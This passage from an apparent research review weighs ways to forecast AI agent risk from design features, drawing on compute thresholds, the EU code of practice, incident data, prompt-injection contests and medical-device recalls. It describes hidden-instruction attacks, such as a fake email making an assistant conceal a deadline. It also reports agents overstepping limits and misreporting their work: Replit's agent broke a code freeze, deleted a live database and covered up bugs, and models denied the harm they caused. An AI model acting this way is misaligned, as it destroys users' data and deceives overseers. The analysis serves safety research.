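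The choice of dimensions matters as much as the weights. In the paper's example, a web agent about to submit a sign-up form gets a total of 58, just below the level at which a person steps in. The three highest dimensions are consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. If all five dimensions have equal weight, removing the other two, privacy and cascading impact, raises the total to 69, so including them makes it less likely that a person checks the form.

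Some schemes don't use weights. Programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule flags any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* uses seven yes-or-no questions to produce a list of missing safeguards rather than a score. Six questions cover the agent's protections, such as narrowly limited credentials and a record of its actions, and the seventh is whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection. Google offers the assessment only as a way to start a conversation.

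### Training compute as a threshold

Lawmakers have mostly used a single design feature, *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion words or word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

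Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk. According to CSET, the models above this threshold include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a lower threshold of 10²³ operations determines which models count as general-purpose. In the United States, an executive order that is no longer in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

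One advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that compute suited a period when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations and the amount of compute largely determined what a model could do.

That relationship has weakened, partly because developers now use much more compute at run time, for example by having a model produce many answers and choose the best, or reason at length before it replies. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute at run time. With these illustrative figures, the first model would be above the EU's threshold and the second well below it. Ansari compared the EU, American and British thresholds and found that none of the duties attached to them depends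 on run-time compute.

Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a trained model. Once a model is inside an agent, tools and memory give it abilities that its training compute does not reflect.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Even without such methods, developers need less compute each year for the same result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models to estimate how fast this requirement falls. They placed all the models on one capability scale, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

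Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is then

*t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

A capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would therefore take 10²⁵ about 15 months later. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because results differ across the three Llama families. It ranges from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year, and at the upper end the same tenfold reduction would take seven months. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient training instead of the most capable ones, they found a ninefold fall each year, so the reduction would take about 13 months. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

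The AI Act dates from June 2024. If the sixfold rate has held in the two and a half years since, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 6^2.5, or about 88. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations today would match one that took almost 10²⁷ when the law was passed. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have had to fall from 10²⁵ to about 10²³, the level at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose.

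Recent figures from Anthropic show how capable a model below a compute threshold can be. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered his post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

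The American reporting rule would not have covered most of these models. The EU's rule may still cover them, since McCandlish gave no figure for each model and one below 10²⁶ can be above 10²⁵. He said only that "most" were below 10²⁶, so the largest may have used more. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a message that Willison reproduces, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger. They may well have become bigger, but most were still below 10²⁶ more than a year later.

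People disagree about whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time, and the answer depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch models that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as efficiency improves, because such a model remains just as useful to an attacker when better ones appear. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it can stay where it is or rise with the frontier. The AI Act is closer to the second purpose, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. By that standard, the Act's threshold was still working in July 2025, when it covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

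OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing shared limits on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a commentator at the evaluation group METR who considers loss a much better guide than compute for that reason. But a developer has to run the trained model to measure its loss, so a limit on loss lacks some of the advantage of one based on a design feature. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

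### The threshold as a first filter

Few supporters of compute thresholds expect them to measure danger. Ansari criticizes the thresholds as a complete system of regulation but considers them a useful first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year. Forty are above the threshold, and five are dangerous, including four of those 40. Testing the 40 produces 36 unnecessary evaluations and misses one dangerous model. Testing all 1,000 might catch it, but would require 25 times as many evaluations. The false alarms do little damage because a developer whose model is above the threshold only has to examine it, and nobody bans the model for being large.

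Missing the fifth model is more serious, because no rule then requires anyone to examine it. Improvements in efficiency make such misses more common, and better tests for models above the threshold can't prevent them. Regulators can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or add other triggers for examination.

### Sources of risk in the EU's code of practice

A provider above the EU's threshold can follow a voluntary code to meet its duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask providers to consider three groups of risk sources. One group has 14 capabilities, including attacking computer systems, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. Another has ten propensities, such as performing unreliably or acting without regard for the law.

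The third group has 13 *affordances* and other sources, which come from how people configure, release or use the model. They include access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the motives of possible attackers. A model's specification would contain only some of these.

The lists include autonomy both as a capability, meaning the model's ability to operate autonomously, and as an affordance, meaning the degree of autonomy people allow it. Feng and colleagues draw this distinction.

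The three groups carry different weight when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. Every provider must consider four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and set measurable tiers for them based on capabilities. It may add propensities or risk estimates. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more likely to deceive people could therefore stay in the same tier, although the wider assessment should still detect the change.

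The code also partly covers run-time compute, which the AI Act does not address. Providers should take into account the computing resources available when a model is in use, as far as they can foresee them. They also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they can define by training compute, run-time compute or affordances.

A provider can skip part of the work if a new model closely resembles an older one, which Samwald and colleagues call the *safe reference model*. The older model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The provider must also know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For a given risk, the new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" on three conditions:

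1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A provider that meets these conditions must still run the benchmarks and identify the risks itself. The exemptions mostly concern outside scrutiny. The provider no longer has to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. It also doesn't need to have such evaluators test the model, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, or publish summaries of its safety reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

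The rule works well when the provider knows what has changed. If a new model can browse the web and the old one couldn't, the third condition requires the provider to consider whether that access increases the risk. The rule works less well for changes nobody has measured. If an update makes a model more likely to follow planted instructions but leaves its benchmark scores the same, a provider that has not tested for this knows of no difference, so the new model may qualify. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a wider safety margin where information is missing. The date rule is harder to defend because it lets a model serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment.

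### Checking ratings against outcomes

Ratings based on design take little work to produce, and they are available early enough to change what a developer builds. Under Khoo and colleagues' scheme, a team that plans to let its agent run code can look up the required safeguards before writing the software. A model also has little opportunity to game such a rating. It may behave better when it detects a test, but it can't change how many operations went into its training or grant itself a permission that Google's servers block.

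That last advantage depends on where the numbers come from. In AURA, a language model can propose the dimensions, set the weights and assign the scores, and the software can run inside the agent whose actions it rates. Text that misleads the agent might then distort the assessment too. Satta Chiris and Mishra recognise that language models alone are unreliable judges of risk, and their scheme includes human input when the scores are uncertain.

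The main weakness of these schemes is that little evidence links higher ratings to more harm. Khoo and colleagues state that their framework has not yet been evaluated empirically. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate theirs with a sample case but do not compare scores with later harm. Feng and colleagues describe how to test an agent's level of autonomy but report no results.

The likelihood scores may partly reflect how often researchers publish an attack. Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through malicious websites a likelihood of 5 for their research assistant, because researchers have demonstrated it several times, and database deletion a 4 for their coding agent. Yet prompt injection was rare among the incidents with real damage that Wang and colleagues collected, and most of those incidents involved no attacker. The comparison is rough, since the two agents do different work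 and stolen data is harder to notice than deleted data.

To test a rating scheme properly, researchers would score many agents before release, keep the scores unchanged and count the harms a year later. Suppose that 3% of agents in the "high" band cause a serious loss in a year, compared with 1% in the "low" band. Researchers would need about 770 agents in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to account for losses that were prevented because a company added safeguards in response to a high score.

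## Comparisons across many systems: incident records, attack contests and medical devices

Without such a trial, researchers can compare existing systems to see whether those with a particular design feature have done more harm or been easier to attack.

### Harm and autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

In the Agent Incident Registry, the catalogue of 487 public events mentioned earlier, Kumar and colleagues assign each event one of four levels of autonomy, a coarser scale than the five user roles described above. An *assistant* works within a conversation started by its user. Microsoft 365 Copilot counts as one in the email attack of June 2025, because it fetched the malicious email while answering its user. An *approval-gated* system needs a person's confirmation before a consequential action. A *semi-autonomous* system takes several such actions by itself within an assigned task, as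 Replit's agent did when it deleted the database. A *fully autonomous* system keeps running without a person checking each step, like a bot that chose and published posts in response to what it read.

The main analysis covers the 336 events in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous ones and 54% for fully autonomous ones. At face value, full autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. Kumar and colleagues reject that reading, and their own counts show why:

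| Autonomy level | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, events in the field | Realised harm, researchers' demonstrations and reports to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, as in the whole catalogue, events in the field (attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker) mostly involve realised harm, and researchers' findings almost never do. But the proportion of field events varies, from 7 of the 83 records for assistants to 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. If every field event had done harm and no researcher's finding had, the shares of records with realised harm at the four levels of autonomy would be 8%, 8%, 31% and 56%, which is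 close to the real figures. The rise therefore depends heavily on how many of each type of system's records come from the field rather than from researchers.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of sources. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the trend nearly vanished. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because the figure for approval-gated systems depends on groups of one or two records. Also, if autonomy does cause accidents, it would lead to more field events involving autonomous systems, so holding the mix constant would hide part of the effect.

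A forecaster needs the number of harms per system in use, which these shares can't provide. Suppose that companies run a million assistants and 100,000 fully autonomous agents. Given the 7 and 32 harmful events, an autonomous agent would be about 46 times as likely to do harm as an assistant. If companies instead run ten million autonomous agents, an autonomous agent would be less than half as likely to do harm. Even with a full count of systems, fully autonomous agents may do different jobs with different tools, and either could account for a difference in harm.

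Kumar and colleagues assign the autonomy label based on how independently a system acted during the event, regardless of what its maker advertised, so the label is also not quite a design feature. If an agent got around its approval step and deleted a database, they would presumably label the event semi-autonomous, although anyone who had read the product's description beforehand would have classed the agent as approval-gated.

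In the main set, 24% of records involve realised harm, but that share depends on a few publishers that supplied many of the records. One independent security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in how they collected and labelled the events.

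### What people let agents do

The registry can't show whether wider access leads to more harm, because Kumar and colleagues could not establish the level of tool access for any of the 487 records. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, does show what access is available. It counted 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending money.

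Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all of these downloads were of tools that can act. The number of packages that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use because they count installations, and one installation counts as a use of every tool in the package. Stein had figures for just 3,854 of the 19,388 packages that contain the tools, and tools that companies build for themselves don't appear. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Human checkers also agreed with the language model's sorting only 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 72% of the time on whether it is general-purpose.

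Even so, downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, a factor of 175. If the rate of harm per installation had stayed the same, incidents would have risen by the same factor, so a growing list of incidents is not in itself evidence that agents have become more dangerous.

The shift towards general-purpose tools also makes specifications less useful. Stein points out that a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser tool can download either a necessary file or malware. A list of Gmail permissions can show that an agent cannot delete mail, but the entry "controls a web browser" rules out very little, because the agent can do most of what a person could do on the websites it can reach.

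The census can't supply the missing count for the registry, because it covers tools rather than agents and doesn't record autonomy.

### Two public contests to attack agents

Organisers of attack contests record failed attacks as well as successful ones, so the total number of attacks is known. They also give many models similar tasks, which makes it easier to test whether larger or more capable models are better at resisting attacks.

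The security company Gray Swan AI held an attack contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models whose names they could not see. Each model acted as an agent in 44 simulated settings, with tools and a set of rules. In one setting, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients and an instruction never to look up anyone but the current user. The attacker had to make the agent reveal someone else's records.

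The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. The medical clerk could access all 100 patients' records, and only a sentence in its instructions kept 99 of them private. Software that gave the clerk only the current patient's record would have prevented this leak, however persuasive the attacker was.

Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it. The gap appeared in every category of harm where contestants tried both methods. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A forecaster can use this difference because an agent's description usually shows whether it reads material from strangers.

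*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest that used only hidden attacks, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal list of emails and miss the deadline.

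The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate was 17 times the lowest, although the two models could be running inside identical products. These rates are not comparable with those from 2025, because contestants that year didn't have to conceal the attack and the organisers calculated success per session.

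The contest's success rates also don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker seldom has, and the organisers asked companies to turn off their additional filters. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work. Contestants could choose which model to attack, so some models received more attempts than others. But most drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so these differences probably don't explain the ranking.

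### Model size, capability and maker

The 2025 contest is a source for the claim that larger models are no more secure. Its paper reports "limited correlation" between robustness and size, but the text discusses only one pair of models, both from one company, which is weak evidence about models in general. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o, and its resistance to attack was not proportionally different.

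A separate study, *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim better. The researchers collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and used a small selection of strong ones to test 34 models. They froze an agent at one moment in its work, inserted an attack into what the model would read next, and scored only the model's reply. The surrounding software was therefore the same for every model. They found no correlation between model size and security, but models that reasoned before answering were more secure.

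The contest evidence on whether reasoning helps models resist attacks is less consistent. In 2025, turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on at least one model, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. A forecaster could reasonably expect a small benefit from reasoning but shouldn't rely on it for a particular model.

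More capable models may be somewhat less vulnerable to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores, but differences in score account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates.

That estimate is very imprecise because it covers only 13 models. By the usual formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with capability offering quite strong protection or with more capable models being slightly easier to attack. The contest shows that the relationship is far from perfect, but doesn't rule one out.

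A model's maker predicted its robustness better than its capability did. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, so capability and robustness rose together within that family. The pattern did not hold between families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that family and training methods matter more than capability.

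Newer benchmarks also find large differences between makers. *INFUSE* (2026) reports attack success rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% for GPT-4o mini and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are all small, cheap models. However, Haiku's success at its ordinary task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack, so a low attack success rate does not mean that an assistant still does its job under attack.

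*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) ran some of the same models inside different agent software on what appear to be legal tasks. Hidden attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time in OpenAI's software and 65.0% in OpenClaw, the assistant that Summer Yue used. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 9.5% in Anthropic's software and 12.5% in OpenClaw. In these tests, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of software. Attacks on a weaker open model succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than on GPT-5.2. The paper attributes this to the model often missing the planted text because it could not take in enough of the material. A rate that is low for this reason could rise as soon as the developer fixed the weakness.

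### Forecasting robustness from a specification

Suppose a company has only a newly released model's specification from which to estimate how well the model will resist planted instructions. The parameter count is almost useless for this. A high capability score is slightly encouraging, and the maker's name is more useful. The name is a proxy for training methods, which the specification seldom describes, but it helps only because people have seen how the maker's other models behaved under attack. A forecast based on the name is therefore based on the observed behaviour of related models.

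An attack success rate measured on one model can be a poor guide to its successor. In the rerun of old attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, so a buyer who assumed the two models would perform alike would have overestimated the newer one's vulnerability almost threefold. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because some of the attacks had been chosen for working on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none had been developed against Gemini 3 Pro. On the legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 56.3% of the time, so even a rate measured on the right model may be badly wrong for a different task.

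Features of the surrounding system may be easier to use. *LivePI* (2026) planted instructions in several channels that an agent reads. Those in group chats succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. The paper attributes the group-chat result at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages. Someone who knew from the specification that the agent read the team's group chat could therefore have made a good forecast for that agent, whichever of these models it used.

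None of these contests or benchmarks measures harm that happens without an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures of this kind, and 87 of them caused real damage. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases, and found that all of the InjecAgent cases involved planted instructions. A model could therefore resist every one and still wipe a database during an ordinary task.

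### Medical devices approved because they resemble older ones

Problems after deployment can be counted more reliably for medical devices than for agents, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and records which ones manufacturers later recall. Nearly all the authorised devices reached the market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, an older device already legally on sale. The process doesn't require a prospective trial on people.

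This is close to a design-based forecast, because the regulator infers that a device will be acceptably safe from its resemblance to one already in use. The EU's code of practice similarly lets a provider rely on a "safe reference model". The older device may itself have reached the market by resembling another. Pai and Mordaunt (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, warn that such chains quickly make it hard to tell why anyone considered a device equivalent. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small changes of material, power source or use can add up along a chain, and links this to the failures of some metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

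Some manufacturers also report clinical studies of how their device performs. Comparing recalls of devices with and without such studies is therefore roughly a natural experiment on the value of observing behaviour before release. However, manufacturers and regulators chose which devices to study, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because manufacturers start most of them voluntarily, so a recall shows that somebody found a fault and acted on it.

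Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA recall records and found that 60 had at least one recall. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of validated devices were recalled, that ratio would imply a recall rate of about 8% for devices without reported validation, with a range of about 5% to 13% across the interval. The whole range is above 3%, which is fairly clear evidence that recalls are more common among devices without reported validation.

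Diagnostic and measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process misses early failures of AI. Tests on patients before release might have caught some of these failures, although it is impossible to tell how many from the recall records.

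### Type of company as a rival explanation

Whether a company was publicly traded predicted recalls more strongly than validation did. Devices from publicly traded companies had an odds ratio of 5.9 for recall (interval 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies.

Company type could distort the result for validation. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. If public companies recall more devices for some unrelated reason and also validate fewer of their devices, validation will look more protective than it is. Lee and colleagues included company type in their model, so the ratio of 2.8 compares devices from the same type of company.

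The adjustment is coarse. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. But a public company might sell far more units and have more staff to handle complaints and issue recalls. A device used in 1,000 hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than a device used in ten hospitals. The model doesn't include the number of units in use, so it can't separate careless design from wide use.

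The riskiness of the device can distort the comparison in the other direction. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) studied 28,556 devices of all kinds and found that those approved through the stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall rate of those cleared through the 510(k) process. Regulators require trials for the riskiest devices, which fail more often or attract more scrutiny, so the higher rate doesn't show that trials make devices less safe. Devices cleared through 510(k) still made up 97% of those recalled, because they far outnumbered the others. A share of incidents can therefore mislead without a count of the devices on the market.

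### A second study with a less certain result

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. These raw figures resemble those of Lee and colleagues.

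After adjustment, the difference shrank to a hazard ratio of 1.39 for missing information, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly recalls occur among devices that have not yet had one, so devices with missing information had an estimated 39% higher recall rate at any given time. The interval runs from a slightly lower rate to a much higher one, and includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still list missing information as a risk factor because they count anything with at least an 80% probability of raising the rate under their model, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

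The smaller ratio does not necessarily refute the earlier study, for two reasons. First, the statistical method deliberately pulls estimates towards 1 unless the evidence is strong, which is sensible with more than 30 possible factors and only 43 recalls. Second, the model holds constant the problems that people reported after release. If poor testing leads to recalls through those problems, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren and colleagues did not adjust for whether a company was public, so that remains a possible explanation in their data.

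The study also looked at behaviour after release, using a tool that collects manufacturers' safety notices from the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. Devices that appeared in these notices but not in the FDA's own database of reported problems were recalled at about four times the rate of devices with no reports (hazard ratio 4.28, interval 1.01 to 13.10). The interval is wide, so the true ratio could be anywhere from almost no difference to 13.

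This apparent success for observing behaviour may not involve any forecasting. Manufacturers issue safety notices to announce that they are correcting a problem, so a European notice and an American recall may be two announcements of the same fault. Ren and colleagues counted notices up to the end of the study in August 2024 and do not say that a notice had to come before the recall to be counted.

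The highest ratio, 4.45, is for a design feature. Devices that combine software with hardware were recalled at a much higher rate than software sold alone, and the interval, 1.92 to 10.66, excludes 1. This could be because hardware adds parts that can fail, such as a scanner's motors, cables and power supply. A recall for a faulty cable counts as much as one for a wrong diagnosis, so the feature helps to predict recalls but is weak evidence of harm from the AI.

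The raw counts from Ren and colleagues can also serve as simple warning rules, scored in the terms introduced earlier:

| Rule for predicting a recall | Devices flagged | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines software and hardware | 239 | 29 | 210 | 14 |
| No clinical study, or information missing | 398 | 30 | 368 | 13 |
| Appears in safety notices or problem reports after release | 77 | 21 | 56 | 22 |

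The design rule catches more of the recalls, but the rule based on reports raises far fewer false alarms. A regulator choosing which devices to inspect might accept the design rule's 210 false alarms, but a hospital deciding which devices to stop using probably would not. The comparison unfairly favours the rule based on reports, because some of its warnings may have come after the recall. That rule also can't help anyone decide whether to release a device.

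### An attempt to predict recalls by machine

Combining many features might do better than any single rule. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) trained a model to predict recalls from information such as a device's medical field, its maker, the number of predicates and the number of patients in its trials. In a test on 261 devices, it identified 10 of the 12 recalled ones with three false alarms. It would rank a randomly chosen recalled device as riskier than a randomly chosen non-recalled one 96% of the time.

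There is reason to doubt this result, which would be remarkable for a forecast made mostly from design. The recalled devices came from an 82-column dataset compiled by Lee and colleagues, and the others came from a separate dataset with 21 columns. Grasel and colleagues then used a language model to fill in missing values, mainly for the recalled devices. The prediction model may have learned to recognise which dataset a device came from, and the same differences would have helped it on the test devices. Grasel and colleagues also chose the test devices at random rather than by date, so the model could learn from devices cleared after the ones it was predicting. A fairer test would collect the same information in the same way for every device, train the model on those cleared before a certain date, and then compare its predictions with the recalls among later ones.

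## Experiments that change one design feature and keep the model fixed

An experimenter can isolate the effect of one design feature by building two versions of a system that differ only in that feature, running the same model in both, and counting the harms in each. Comparisons between existing products can't isolate that effect.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he tried building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. He had a prototype within hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was inventing data and covering up bugs, and it then deleted his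 live database.

The database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. The agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demo, but the data were real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

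At the time, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an application. A reviewer who knew this could have predicted that a mistake during testing might destroy live data. SaaStr writes that Lemkin's team never imagined the databases would be the same. The freeze did not protect the data because it was only an instruction. Lemkin concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in Replit, and seconds after he posted this on 20 July, the agent broke another freeze.

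Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and within days the company began to separate the development and live databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a read-only copy of the live database but cannot modify the database itself. The agent can still cause data loss in a narrower set of cases, because its changes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, carry over to the live one when a user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so this last safeguard depends on the user's attention.

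### A rebuild with a matched control

Wang and colleagues use the deletion to explain ROGUE-AI, their method for testing what caused a reported incident. They rebuilt the incident offline as a small software project in which a model has to repair a broken feature for searching executives' records. The instructions include a code freeze, and a project file documents that the tests share the live database. Running the tests, which is the usual way to check a repair, recreates the table of executives and wipes all 1,206 invented records. In the *matched control*, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else stays the same, including the task and the freeze.

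After each session, a program inspects the database to determine whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's account, because agents often misreport what they did. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, across all the incidents that the researchers rebuilt, the hazard's effect τ (the rate of harm with the hazard minus the rate without it) is:

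τ ≈ 64/357 − 1/549 ≈ 0.18

Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid rebuild:

1. Some behaviour can cause the harm when the hazard is present. Otherwise every model would look safe.
2. No behaviour can cause the harm in the control.
3. The two versions differ only in the hazard. A program compares their files, tools and prompts.
4. An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard, with no more pressure on the agent than the report describes.
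5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps.

If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt environment. The other two determine how far the estimate applies to the original incident. Seven rebuilds did not meet the third condition because every control also differed from the incident version in some other way, so part of the measured effect in those rebuilds may have another cause.

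The fifth condition is hard to confirm for the Replit case because outsiders don't have the logs. The agent's messages suggest that it ran destructive commands after seeing empty query results, and they don't mention a test suite. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database, so it is plausible that a test run caused the loss. The rebuild shows that a shared database can lead to this loss during ordinary work, but it doesn't establish whether that happened in July 2025.

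### Results with five current models

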